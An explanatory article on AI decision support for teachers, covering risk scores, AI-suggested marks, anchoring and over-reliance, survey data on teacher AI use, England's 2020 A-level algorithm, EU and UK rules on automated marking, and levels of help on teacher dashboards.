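# AI decision support for teachers: levels of assistance, and how educators use predictions and suggested marks

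## What AI decision support for teachers is

AI decision support for teachers is software that gives teachers information or advice to help them make decisions. It may provide a chart of who has finished an exercise, a warning that a student is falling behind, a suggested mark for a piece of work or a draft comment. This output usually comes from a statistical model fitted to the records of earlier students, or from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Software that automatically moves a student to easier exercises is not decision support, because the teacher doesn't make the decision.

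*Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, sorts the uses of AI in education into five groups, two of which bear directly on teachers' decisions. Learning analytics, the analysis of data about how students work, includes predicting their performance and their risk of dropping out. Instructional assistance includes automated grading and recommending interventions to the teacher. A single product can do both, which gives the teacher two quite different kinds of advice to handle. Whether the advice helps depends on both its accuracy and how the teacher uses it. A correct warning does no good if the teacher ignores it, and a wrong mark that the teacher accepts without checking does the same harm as one the software enters on its own.

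### One class, followed through the loop

In an invented example, Mrs Dunne teaches science to 28 fifteen-year-olds. It is November, and the school year ends in June. One student, Tess, has just handed in a page of conclusions drawn from a table of bean plant measurements. Mrs Dunne marks it with a rubric, a list of criteria and the marks each one earns: 4 for a conclusion that fits the table, 4 for using its figures as evidence, and 2 for naming a weakness in the experiment. Her AI decision support software flags Tess as likely to fail the year and suggests 5 out of 10 for the exercise.

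There are six steps between Tess's work and her school record. The first is data. The school's system holds her attendance, her marks since September, her late homework and the text of the exercise, but not the reason for the gap in October, when she was at home with a broken wrist.

The next step is prediction. One model compares Tess's record with those of earlier students and estimates that her chance of failing, called her risk score, is 0.7. The school flags every student whose score is above a threshold of 0.6. A language model takes the exercise and the rubric and returns 3 marks for the conclusion, 1 for evidence and 1 for the weakness.

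The third step, display, is easy to overlook because it seems cosmetic. Somebody chose to put Tess's name in red at the top of the class list and to open her exercise with a 5 already in the mark box. If the box had been empty, with the 5 one click away, Mrs Dunne would have had a different task, even though the prediction was the same.

Mrs Dunne then has to make sense of the information and decide how to act on it. *Teacher and Student Facing Learning Analytics*, by van Leeuwen, Teasley and Wise in the *Handbook of Learning Analytics*, separates these two steps and treats each as a source of difficulty. She may understand why the name is red and still not know what would help. The action she chooses (a call home, a place in the Thursday study session, or nothing) leaves a record, such as a mark in the gradebook and perhaps a note about support.

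The process is a loop, because the risk model draws on the recorded marks again in December. If Mrs Dunne let a mistaken 5 stand in November, Tess's risk score may rise as a result, and the second warning will look better founded than it is.

Schools and vendors often say such an arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or make the decision before it takes effect, whether or not the law requires it. The term is loose enough to cover both a teacher who rereads every exercise and one who clicks through 28 in a minute.

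### Three decisions on three clocks

Software can help Mrs Dunne with three decisions. They differ in how fast she must make them, how soon a mistake becomes apparent, and how much harm it does.

| Decision | What she sees | When she can find out it was wrong | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to help in the next minute | Tess has spent six minutes on one question | As soon as she walks over | A wasted minute, while another student waits |
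| Whom to support this term | A risk score of 0.7 and a red name | June at the earliest | A study place for a student who did not need it, or none for one who did |
| What mark to record | A suggested 5 out of 10 | Now, if she reads the exercise against the rubric | Anything from a misleading hint to a lost place on a course |

The bottom row covers a wide range because a suggested mark can be used in different ways. Formative feedback is comments meant to help a student improve, with no recorded result. If the 5 is only a hint to Tess about her use of evidence, a mistake does limited damage and she can dispute the mark. Consequential grading produces a result that goes on record and affects progression, certification or admission. The bean-plant exercise could be practice in one school and a tenth of the year's grade in another. The suggestion would look the same on screen in both schools,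 so the school has to make sure it is treated with more care when it counts towards a grade.

### What the teacher can check, and when

Suppose Mrs Dunne reads the page and sees that Tess has written that the plants by the window grew to about twice the height of the others. Tess has put a figure from the table into words, but the model scored her evidence at only 1. Mrs Dunne raises that score to 3, which brings the total from 5 to 7. She needed only the work, the rubric and her own knowledge of the subject to make the change.

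This kind of check has limits. A rubric reduces disagreement but doesn't eliminate it, and a colleague might have given a 6, so a "wrong" mark has to mean something like one "outside what careful markers would give". The check also uses up the time the tool was supposed to save, because reading the whole class's work at four minutes an exercise takes nearly two hours with or without a suggested mark. But a teacher who reads none of it has left the decision to the tool.

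Mrs Dunne cannot make this check with the risk score, because the outcome it predicts is seven months away. Waiting does not fully solve the problem, because she will presumably try to prevent that outcome. If Tess joins the Thursday session and passes in June, either the forecast was too pessimistic or the help worked, and Tess's own record cannot show which. Even without any help, a single result is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If a sound model gives ten students a score of 0.7, about seven should fail and three should pass, and Tess may be one of the three. People can therefore judge such a model only over groups of students, with measures such as precision (the share of flagged students who would in fact fail) and recall (the share of failing students whom the model flags).

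In November, Mrs Dunne can check the data behind the forecast. If October's absences account for much of the 0.7, she has a good reason to discount it, because she knows about the wrist, which is information the model lacks.

Some cases fall between a forecast and a suggested mark. Software meant to detect AI-written text assesses something that has already happened, so in principle the answer exists, but Mrs Dunne cannot find it by rereading the page. For her, the detector's output is more like a forecast than a mark, although she receives it while marking the same piece of work.

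Research on how people make decisions with AI advice leans heavily towards forecasts. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) reviewed the study designs of over 100 papers, in fields from medicine to criminal justice. The education tasks they list are forecasting students' performance, predicting dropout, predicting or making admission decisions, and answering law school admission test questions. They do not list marking students' work. General findings about how people treat AI advice should therefore be applied with some caution to suggested marks, where the teacher has the evidence to hand.

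### What the software can supply besides a number

When a teacher cannot check a prediction directly, the next best thing is to know how far to trust it. Lai and colleagues describe several elements of assistance a system can provide, which fall into three kinds.

AI decision support can give teachers three kinds of information. The first is the prediction itself, such as a 0.7 probability that a student will fail or a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The second is information about that prediction. This may be a statement of uncertainty ("between 4 and 7") or an explanation, such as the three rubric scores that make up the 5, or a note that absences in October account for most of the risk. The third is information about the model as a whole, such as how many of the students it flagged last year went on to fail, or how often its marks fell within one point of the teachers' marks.

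The value of these additions depends on the decision. For the suggested mark, the breakdown by criterion is the most useful because it shows Mrs Dunne which paragraph to reread. Reasons for the risk score help her spot the broken wrist, but they cannot show her that the forecast is right, since a plausible reason can accompany a bad forecast as easily as a good one. To judge the forecast, she has to rely mostly on the model's past record. Designers also choose how far the tool should go, from showing data to proposing an action, and this is a separate choice from how much they disclose about the model.

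### Accepting, overriding and being pulled

An override is when a teacher departs from the system's recommendation, as Mrs Dunne did when she changed the 5 to a 7. If she had confirmed the 5, that would have been over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong recommendation. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. For example, the software suggests a 5 for another student whose work deserves a 5, but Mrs Dunne gives a 7 because she has grown suspicious of the tool.

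All of this assumes that somebody can tell which recommendations were right. A second careful marker can check suggested marks the same week. Nobody can tell in November whether the risk score was right, and a school that counts how often teachers follow the flags is measuring only their compliance.

Anchoring is harder to see. It happens when a number that a person has already seen pulls their own number towards it. For example, Mrs Dunne might have given Tess 7 if the mark box had been empty, but with a suggested 5 in it, she reads the page, disagrees, and gives 6. The log records an override, which an auditor may take as proof of independent judgement, even though the suggestion lowered Tess's mark by one. A count of overrides cannot reveal this effect, so somebody has to compare marks given with the suggestion in view against marks given without it.

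### How many teachers use AI for this

In recent American surveys about six teachers in ten use AI for some part of their work, and far fewer use it for marking.

EdWeek's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) gives the most recent overall figure. Of 590 teachers surveyed between August and October 2026, 62% said they were using AI tools in their classrooms a little, some or a lot, up from 34% in 2023 and 61% in 2025. Brenan's *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (2026) gives 59% for the previous year, based on Gallup's polling.

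These numbers depend a lot on how the survey question is worded. EdWeek's figure for 2023 was 34%, but in *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, Kaufman, Woo and colleagues cite a survey by the research organisation RAND in which nearly one in five teachers used AI tools for teaching in autumn 2023. They warn that measurement problems make the true level hard to know. The plateau is also open to doubt, since EdWeek reports a RAND finding that use of AI for maths teaching rose from 45% to 74% between 2025 and 2026.

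Gallup surveyed 2,232 public school teachers in March and April 2025 for *Unlocking Six Weeks a Year With AI* (2025). In the survey, 60% said they had used AI tools, "like chatbots, adaptive learning systems, or other interactive AI platforms", for their work that school year. At least once a month, 37% used AI to prepare lessons, 16% to grade and 12% to analyse student data. Grading and data analysis were among the three least common uses Gallup asked about.

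A year later, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 545 teachers for its *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), and 62% had used AI to help with their work as a teacher. Of those users, 15% ticked "grading or providing written feedback on student work", which is about 9% of all teachers. The 9% is not directly comparable with the earlier survey's 16%, because the earlier survey asked about the frequency of each task, while Ipsos gave teachers a list to tick. Both surveys also combined grading and feedback in a single item, so neither shows how many teachers use AI for marks that count. The ranking of tasks is more reliable than the percentages. American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026), a study of a single district where 94% of educators used AI, also found that scoring, feedback and the analysis of student work were among the less common uses.

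The same Ipsos poll suggests that AI detection software also influences marking. Of the teachers who had ever used it, 26% said they relied on it a little or a lot for grading. That is roughly 15% of all teachers, more than the share who said they use AI to grade.

It is harder to count the teachers who use AI for monitoring, because none of these surveys measures how many receive risk scores. Ipsos did not offer monitoring as an option, and Gallup's closest figure was the 12% who use AI to analyse student data. The share who receive risk scores could be well above 12%, since a teacher who sees a student's name in red on the school's dashboard may not think of that as using an AI tool.

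Most teachers who use AI for marking have to work out the rules for themselves. Gallup's *Closing the Expectations Gap* (2026) surveyed 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026 and found that 58% of those to whom the task applied had received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Malek Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that, among teachers with some guidance on AI grading, 54% found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged the practice, 36% felt encouraged and 10% felt discouraged.

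A first design rule follows from the difference between marks and forecasts. For every output the teacher sees, the designer should write down which decision it serves, and how and when the teacher could learn that the output is wrong. If she could learn this only after she has to decide, the tool should show her the model's past record and the data behind the prediction, and nobody should count her approval as a check. This rule rests on an argument about what a teacher can know when she decides, not on a trial.

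## Deciding which judgements the teacher must make

Once a designer has listed the decisions a tool supports, someone must decide which of them a person has to make. The dispute is about consequential grading, since few people mind if software marks a practice quiz. People usually give five reasons for keeping a teacher responsible for consequential grading: she knows the student, she can explain a mark and change it, she can answer for mistakes, she learns from marking, and students may not accept a mark from a machine. Some of these reasons are better than others, and they do not all apply to the same decisions.

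### Knowing the student

Mrs Dunne knows why Tess missed lessons in October, and the software lacks that information. This is a strong reason to leave decisions about support with her, but a much weaker reason to let her decide the mark. A mark records how good a piece of work is, and a pupil's broken wrist does not make her page about bean plants any better. Exam boards take the same view. They send scripts to examiners who have never met the candidates, and they deal with illness through a separate procedure.

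Knowing the student can also distort the mark. Burgess and Greaves (2013), in *Test Scores, Subjective Assessment, and Stereotyping of Ethnic Minorities*, compared teachers' assessments of 11-year-olds in England with the same children's results in externally marked tests. Relative to white children, teachers tended to underrate Black Caribbean and Black African children and to overrate Indian and Chinese children. Quinn (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, gave American teachers the same sample of a young child's writing, with details that suggested either a Black or a white author. Teachers were about five percentage points less likely to judge the work at grade level when the author seemed to be Black. The gap did not appear when teachers used a rubric with specific criteria.

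Even unbiased markers disagree. *Marking Consistency Metrics* (2018), by Ofqual, the regulator of exams and qualifications in England, compared examiners' marks with those agreed by senior examiners. A candidate's chance of getting the grade implied by the senior examiners' marks ranged from 96% in a mathematics qualification to 52% in an English language and literature qualification. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* adds that human markers are also prone to tiredness and drift. The association exists to promote technology in assessment and gives no figures for either problem, but the general point is sound.

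None of this shows that software should take over marking. Quinn's result favours a clear rubric, and a school can also hide names. A model may also be biased. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) warns that AI can reproduce the bias in its training data and can perform differently across demographic groups. To control inconsistency, exam boards train examiners on one mark scheme, monitor marking throughout and have senior examiners review samples, according to Ofqual's May newsletter (2026). A teacher marking her own class alone has few of these checks, so the objection to human marking applies most strongly to her. This is a good reason to use a second marker, and AI could help with that. Ofqual thinks AI is promising for checking human marking and for training new markers.

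### Explaining a mark and changing it

Tess may want to know why she got a 5. Mrs Dunne can reread the page, explain her reasons and change the mark if they don't hold up. A language model can also produce reasons, but they may not describe how it arrived at the mark. Ofqual objects that such explanations can be unreliable, missing or hard to interpret. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a mark. He also thought the present appeals system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

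This reason does not quite prove that a person must mark first. A school could let software mark everything and have Mrs Dunne re-mark on request, and every student would still have someone to explain the result and change it. But appeals mostly catch marks that are too low, and only when the student notices the error and feels able to argue. A student who gets a 7 for work worth 5 has no reason to object.

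### Answering for mistakes

Awarding bodies in England put responsibility on a named person. One of them, NCFE, states in its guidance *Using AI with confidence* that assessors are fully accountable for the marks and feedback they give, even when they use AI tools.

When a teacher must approve suggested marks, the school may have someone to blame for errors without anyone having checked the marks. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this arrangement after the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash, because a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails. If the school gives Mrs Dunne ten minutes to approve 28 suggested marks, her signature gives Tess's parents very little assurance that she checked Tess's mark. Even when teachers do review AI output, they leave some errors uncorrected.

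The best reply is that Mrs Dunne can be held responsible for a mark only if she has the work in front of her, enough time to read it, and the authority to change the result without having to justify the change to the software's owner. If the school withholds any of these, the managers who set up the arrangement should be held responsible for its errors.

### What marking teaches the teacher

Edutopia's *A Case for Human Evaluation of Student Work* (2026) is an essay by an English teacher who uses AI for other tasks but refuses to mark with it. She considers the hours she has spent on students' writing over 20 years her richest professional development. She starts reading as soon as her first class hands in an assignment, while later classes are still working on it, and changes her instructions if students have misunderstood them. Allgood and Aniefuna (2026), in *What Students Gain When Teachers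 — Not AI — Grade Students’ Work*, describe a more systematic approach. Allgood, then teaching seventh-grade English in Florida, gave her students diagnostic tests, mapped the results across all her classes, planned lessons around the gaps and retested the same skills after four or five weeks. She reports that all her students passed the state exam that year, but there was no comparison class, so her marking may have had little to do with it.

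However, the Edutopia teacher admits that writing comments for almost 200 students can take weeks, and she sometimes gives only rubric scores when she wants to return work sooner.

The benefit comes from reading the work, though, and awarding the mark adds little. If the marks didn't count, Mrs Dunne could probably learn which mistakes are common by reading ten of her 28 exercises and let the software mark the rest. The argument for reading it herself is strongest for practice exercises, even though no exam rule requires her to mark them, because when a stranger marks the final exam in June, she learns nothing from it in time to help Tess.

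### Whether students accept a machine's mark

Ofqual argues that students put years of effort into qualifications on the understanding that trained people will mark their exams, and that the qualifications become less valuable if people lose confidence in them. How students feel about AI marking seems to depend on the setting.

*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 155 students on an introductory computing course at an American university. The students explained pieces of code in plain English, and a grader built on GPT-4 marked their answers. The researchers told 81 students how the grader worked, how many real answers it had been tested on and how accurate it had been. They told the other 74 only that it was AI.

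On a scale from -2 (disagree) to 2 (agree), the informed group averaged 0.90 on the statement that the grading was accurate, compared with 0.59 in the other group. The information did not make them keener to have the tool grade their exams, which both groups mildly favoured (0.78 and 0.84). Both groups averaged almost zero on whether they would rather wait a week for human feedback.

These students were more favourable to AI marking than those who fear rejection might expect. But they were doing a short exercise for a little extra credit, on a course where staff already checked automated exam marks and students could appeal. Some of them wrote that a person should verify grades that count. Earlier studies that Orgill and colleagues review were less favourable, including one on mathematical proofs in which only about half the students were satisfied with the AI grader. Students may well accept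 AI marking for simple tasks if a person will review the mark on request, so it would be unwise to defend human marking by claiming that students will always refuse AI marking.

### The A-level grades of 2020

In August 2020, England gave its 18-year-olds A-level grades from a statistical model. Four days later, it decided to use the grade the teacher had submitted wherever that was higher. A-level grades run from A* to E, and universities base their offers on them. The model was a formula, not AI in the sense of a language model, but it raised the same question of who should decide.

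On 18 March 2020, the government announced that it was cancelling the exams because of the pandemic. According to Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), teachers instead submitted a centre assessment grade for each student in each subject, which was the grade they thought the student would most likely have achieved. They also ranked the students, because research suggests that people are better at comparing students than at predicting their results.

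The teachers' grades were generous. Had Ofqual used them unchanged, the share of A* grades would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day. That is natural when predicting for one student, but in any year some students have a bad day. Schools also differed in how generous they were, so identical students could have received different grades.

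Ofqual therefore adjusted the results with what it called the Direct Centre Performance model. For most classes, the model worked out how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject and then handed them out in the teachers' rank order. In outline, the predicted share of students getting a particular grade was:

C + r(q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's earlier students who got that grade in that subject. The model adjusts C for the ability of this year's group using q, p and r, where q is the share of this year's students expected to get the grade given their previous exam results, p is the same figure for the earlier students, and r is the proportion of this year's students whose previous results are on file.

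In an invented example, a chemistry class has 20 students, and 10% of the school's chemists got an A in past years. This year's group is slightly stronger, so q is 25% and p is 20%, and r is 0.8. The predicted share of As is 10% + 0.8 × 5%, or 14%, which is about three students. If the teacher submitted six As, the students ranked fourth, fifth and sixth get a B, however good their work was, because the calculation doesn't use the grades she submitted.

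Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades in classes with fewer than 15 students, counting past entries as well as current ones, because no model can reliably predict the results of a handful of students. Those grades were generous, so small classes did well.

Nationally, the results that students received on 13 August looked reasonable. The share of grades at A or above rose by only 2.4 percentage points, and 96.4% of grades were within one grade of the teacher's. But the model lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had submitted, mostly by one grade, and a single grade can decide whether a student gets a university place. It most clearly disadvantaged able students in larger classes at schools with weak records. Independent schools tend to have smaller classes, and in Ofqual's figures their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points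 at comprehensives. Ofqual's equalities analysis found no evidence that the process had introduced bias, but that finding was about groups and does not rule out unfairness to individual students.

Students protested, and on 17 August Ofqual gave way. Its chair, Roger Taylor, acknowledged that the approach had caused anguish and damaged public confidence. *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020) records the decision to award the teachers' grades instead. Students kept the calculated grade if it was higher (*Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). No student could now receive less than the teacher's grade, so national results were at least as high as those Ofqual had called implausible.

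The change replaced one unfairness with another, because students with cautious teachers now competed for places against students with generous teachers, and nothing corrected for the difference.

The episode counts heavily against using a model of schools to decide individual students' results. When Ofqual tested the method on 2019 data, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries, the predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. That is respectable for a forecast, but a student whose prediction is one grade out gets the wrong result. Teachers had also supplied millions of judgements, but they could not see or correct the calculated grades before the grades took effect, and students could not appeal against their rank.

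The 2020 grading also counts against relying on teacher judgement with no outside check. The teachers knew their students well and were mostly acting in good faith, yet their grades would have nearly doubled the share of A*s. In a normal year, exam boards moderate teachers' coursework marks to bring schools to a common standard. Because students did not sit the 2020 exams, nobody can say which set of grades was closer to the truth.

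### The rules on AI marking

Annex III of the European Union's 2024 AI Act classes AI systems intended "to evaluate learning outcomes" as high-risk, which is wide enough to include a tool that only suggests marks. The Act exempts systems that perform a narrow or preparatory task or check work a person has already finished, unless they profile people. Software that looks for anomalies in Mrs Dunne's completed marking might qualify for the exemption, but software that enters a mark before she reads the page is less likely to.

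Under Article 14, developers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on them, and disregard or reverse their output. Under Article 26, the school must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a teacher to mark each piece of work herself. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

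Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but they can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a school to argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because a teacher clicks to approve each mark. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculated people's credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it had decided nothing because the banks made the lending decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The ruling concerned credit, and applying it to marks is an inference, but a school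 whose staff approve nearly every suggestion unread would be in a similar position. Britain has since rewritten its version of the article. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, even if someone nominally reviews it.

England's exam rules are more specific. Ofqual told awarding organisations in September 2023 that AI could not be the sole marker of students' work, partly because its rules require a human judgement (Ofqual, 2024). Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* attributes this to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person, and notes that the rule also covers work marked by schools. Ofqual updated its policy paper on AI on 16 July 2026, but its regulatory approach is unchanged, according to the notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to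 regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. These rules apply to regulated qualifications, so they do not cover Mrs Dunne's homework and class tests.

A rule that AI must not be the sole marker requires little if a teacher can satisfy it with a glance. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the large exam boards, is much stricter about coursework. Its *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) allows a school to let teachers use AI to help with marking, but a human assessor must review all the work in full and determine the mark it deserves, whatever the tool suggested. The assessor remains responsible for that mark. A teacher who follows this rule saves little reading time, and perhaps none.

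The permission still caused a row when the Mail on Sunday reported it in November 2026. Amar Ujala's *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026), an Indian newspaper's account of that report, says that Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's school in London, called the guidance absurd. He complained that teachers had no training and could use any chatbot they liked. *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, from the news site Head Topics, gives the official replies. JCQ said AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking. The Department for Education said AI can reduce workload if teachers use it safely but cannot replace their judgement on final marks. The education secretary, Lucy Powell, had told Parliament that she did not believe AI had a place in marking at all, which is hard to reconcile with what JCQ permits.

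In Texas, by contrast, the state education agency began using an automated engine in 2024 to score written answers in state tests, some of which students must pass to graduate. It sent roughly a quarter of the answers to human scorers, so a person sees only some of them, which would not meet Ofqual's requirement for human judgement. The Edutopia teacher writes that in her own state, which she does not name, districts appealed against AI scores on an English exam and human scorers came back with significantly different results. She gives no figures, and districts presumably appealed where they already suspected errors.

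### Sorting the decisions

A school can sort its own decisions by asking four questions about each.

1. **Stakes.** What will the result affect, and does it go on record?
2. **Reversibility.** If it is wrong, how soon must someone notice for a correction to restore what the student lost?
3. **Missing context.** What would a careful person want to know that the software does not have?
4. **Appeal.** Can the student see the result, ask a named person why, and get it changed in time?

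When a grade has serious consequences, a qualified person should decide it from the work itself, and someone else should hear any appeal. This applies regardless of the answers to the other questions. When the stakes are lower, the teacher should still decide if a correction would come too late, important context is missing, or the student has no real way to object, though she can use the software's output. She can leave all other judgements to the software and read a sample.

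| | Practice quiz | Term report | Final examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | No recorded result | Goes to parents, and may influence which class she joins | Certificate and next course |
| Reversibility | Next lesson | Partly, once people have read it | Poor after places have gone |
| Missing context | Little | A lot | Little that should affect the mark |
| Appeal | Ask the teacher | Ask the teacher, if the school allows changes | Formal review |
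| Who decides | Software, with a sample read by the teacher | The teacher | A trained examiner |

When Mrs Dunne checks a sample of answers from the practice quiz, she should include some that the software marked as right. Tess will probably complain if a correct answer is marked wrong, but she has little reason to question a mark she didn't earn. In a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues, which Orgill and colleagues summarise, students were less likely to spot an automated grader's mistake when it had wrongly accepted their answer, and those mistakes harmed their learning.

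Mrs Dunne's knowledge of Tess matters most in the term report. Software can collect the marks and draft a sentence about falling attendance, but only Mrs Dunne can see that the sentence is unfair to Tess, who has a broken wrist. If the school uses the report to decide which course Tess may take next year, the report counts as consequential grading and needs an independent route of appeal.

An examiner, rather than Mrs Dunne, should be responsible for the judgement in the final examination. The examiner should have the script and the mark scheme, and should have no opinion of Tess. AI can help check the examiner's consistency, the use Ofqual finds promising, but English rules do not allow it to replace the examiner's judgement.

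The design rule is that a person must decide wherever a result goes on record and affects a student's next step, and must have the student's work, the time and the authority to change the result. For regulated qualifications in England, the law already requires a human judgement. The wider rule has moderate support. The 2020 results are a strong warning against grades that nobody can correct, and the studies of bias and inconsistency are good reasons to check teachers' judgements as well. The four questions rest on argument, and no trial has compared schools that use them to sort decisions with schools that don't.

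## Choosing how much help the tool gives

Even when a teacher makes the final decision, software can help by identifying a student who is in difficulty, suggesting a reason, or proposing what to do next. *Orchestration tools to support the teacher during student collaboration* (2019) reviewed software that helps teachers manage group work and found that most of the tools only displayed information. The evidence on whether they improved teachers' practice was mixed. A designer who wants a tool to do more has to choose which parts of the teacher's work it should take over.

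### Four levels of help

*From mirroring to guiding* (Soller, Martinez and colleagues, 2005) sorts software for group work by how far it goes beyond displaying data. Mirroring systems show group members what they have done, metacognitive tools summarise the state of the group's work in a few indicators, and coaching systems interpret those indicators and give advice. *The function of teacher dashboards depends on the amount of time pressure* (van Leeuwen and Rummel, 2022) builds on this idea and distinguishes four levels for dashboards, the screens on which teachers follow their students' work: mirroring, alerting, advising and intervening. The levels differ in who detects a problem, who interprets it and who acts.

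In an invented example, Mr Hale's class of 24 nine-year-olds is working on fractions in pairs, using tablets. Ravi and Joan are stuck adding 1/2 and 1/3, and have entered 2/5 four times.

A mirroring dashboard shows data about students without highlighting what deserves attention. Mr Hale can see how many tasks each pair has finished and how many attempts they needed. Ravi and Joan's four attempts are on the screen, along with the figures for 11 other pairs, but Mr Hale has to spot them, decide whether four is a lot, and work out what has gone wrong.

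An alerting dashboard shows the same data and puts an exclamation mark beside Ravi and Joan. The software flags them by comparing them with a standard that somebody chose, such as three attempts at one task. Mr Hale no longer has to find the pair, but he still doesn't know whether they are confused, bored or arguing.

An advising dashboard adds a note, which might say that the pair seem to be adding the tops and the bottoms of the fractions, and that Mr Hale could ask them whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. It is less, so it can't be the answer to a half plus something. He can ask that question, ask a different one, or decide that another pair needs him more.

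At the intervening level, the software puts the question on the children's screens without waiting for the teacher. This is no longer decision support, although the teacher may have chosen to switch the feature on.

| Level | Who detects the problem | Who interprets it | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | Teacher | Teacher | Teacher |
| Alerting | Software | Teacher | Teacher |
| Advising | Software | Software proposes, teacher judges | Teacher |
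| Intervening | Software | Software | Software |

Each level of help adds something that can be wrong. Suppose Joan has been doing all the typing and Ravi gave up ten minutes ago. The count of four attempts is still correct, and Mr Hale still goes to the right table if he follows the exclamation mark. If he reads the note about adding tops and bottoms, he arrives with the wrong idea of the problem, though he will probably notice that Ravi has stopped working. With the automatic message, the two children get a hint about fractions when they have a different problem, and Mr Hale may never find out.

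The lack of an alert can also mislead a teacher. A mirroring dashboard doesn't flag any pairs, so Mr Hale has to scan them all. Once some pairs have exclamation marks, he may assume that the others are fine.

### Other ways of dividing the work

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can have the machine do a lot or a little of each, although the four dashboard levels may suggest that a tool has to move up them one at a time. Mr Hale's software, for example, could record every tap on every tablet and analyse the children's errors in great detail, but leave the choice of action entirely to him.

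They also list finer steps for choosing an action. A machine might offer every option, narrow them to a few, suggest one, carry out its suggestion once a person approves, or act unless the person objects within a set time. The last step fits awkwardly into the dashboard levels. If the software will message Ravi and Joan in ten seconds unless Mr Hale cancels, he can stop it in theory, but he will miss the chance if he is helping another pair, so a designer should treat such a tool as intervening.

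Inge Molenaar, a Dutch education researcher, proposed a scale for classrooms in *Towards hybrid human-AI learning technologies* (2022). Like the scales for self-driving cars, it has six levels, from full teacher control to full automation. At the levels in between, the software controls some tasks and the teacher supervises or takes over. The dashboard levels describe the help a teacher gets with one problem, while Molenaar's scale covers the running of the whole lesson, including the students' software, which already makes decisions in many lessons. For example, Snappet, a program common in Dutch primary schools, chooses each child's next adaptive problem so that the child has a 75% chance of getting it right. It still chooses these problems when the teacher's dashboard is only a mirroring one.

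### Evidence without a recommendation

A tool can also help a teacher interpret a problem without telling her what to conclude. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) calls this evaluative AI. He objects that a recommendation leaves people to accept or reject the machine's conclusion, when they would do better to weigh several possibilities. He proposes that software present evidence for and against each possibility and let the person decide.

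For Ravi and Joan, the screen might list two possible explanations. The repeated answer of 2/5 suggests that they don't know how to add fractions, but they got the previous two additions right. Nearly all the taps came from Joan's tablet, which suggests that Ravi has stopped taking part, but the microphone has picked up both their voices. Mr Hale would have to decide for himself, but he would know what to look for when he reached their table.

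This option takes longer to read than an exclamation mark, so it suits decisions that can wait until after the lesson. It would also suit a meeting about whether a student needs extra support this term, where a recommendation might end the discussion too early. The designer still chooses which explanations and evidence to include, so the option isn't neutral, and a teacher may never think of an explanation that is missing from the list. The case for using it in schools is mostly theoretical so far, because the dashboard experiments compared only mirroring, alerting and advising.

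### What teachers notice with each kind of dashboard

In the 2019 experiment that van Leeuwen and Rummel later followed up, 53 trainee and newly qualified primary teachers in the Netherlands looked at invented classes of five pairs of children working on fractions. Each teacher used a mirroring, an alerting or an advising dashboard and saw eight classes. In six of the classes one pair had a problem, such as being stuck on a task or hardly talking to each other, and in the other two nobody did. The teachers had up to seven minutes for each class, then named the pair that needed help, if any, and explained what they thought was wrong.

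For the 2022 experiment, van Leeuwen and Rummel recruited 35 teachers with similar backgrounds and gave them 50 seconds per class. They dropped the alerting dashboard and compared only mirroring and advising.

| | Mirroring, 2019 | Alerting, 2019 | Advising, 2019 | Mirroring, 2022 | Advising, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes judged correctly, out of 8 | 6.50 | 6.82 | 7.11 | 6.65 | 7.50 |
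| Mental effort, from 1 to 9 | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.07 | 4.52 | 2.77 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.12 | 7.15 | 7.55 | 6.74 | 7.94 |
| Average seconds per class | 59.1 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 50 at most | 50 at most |

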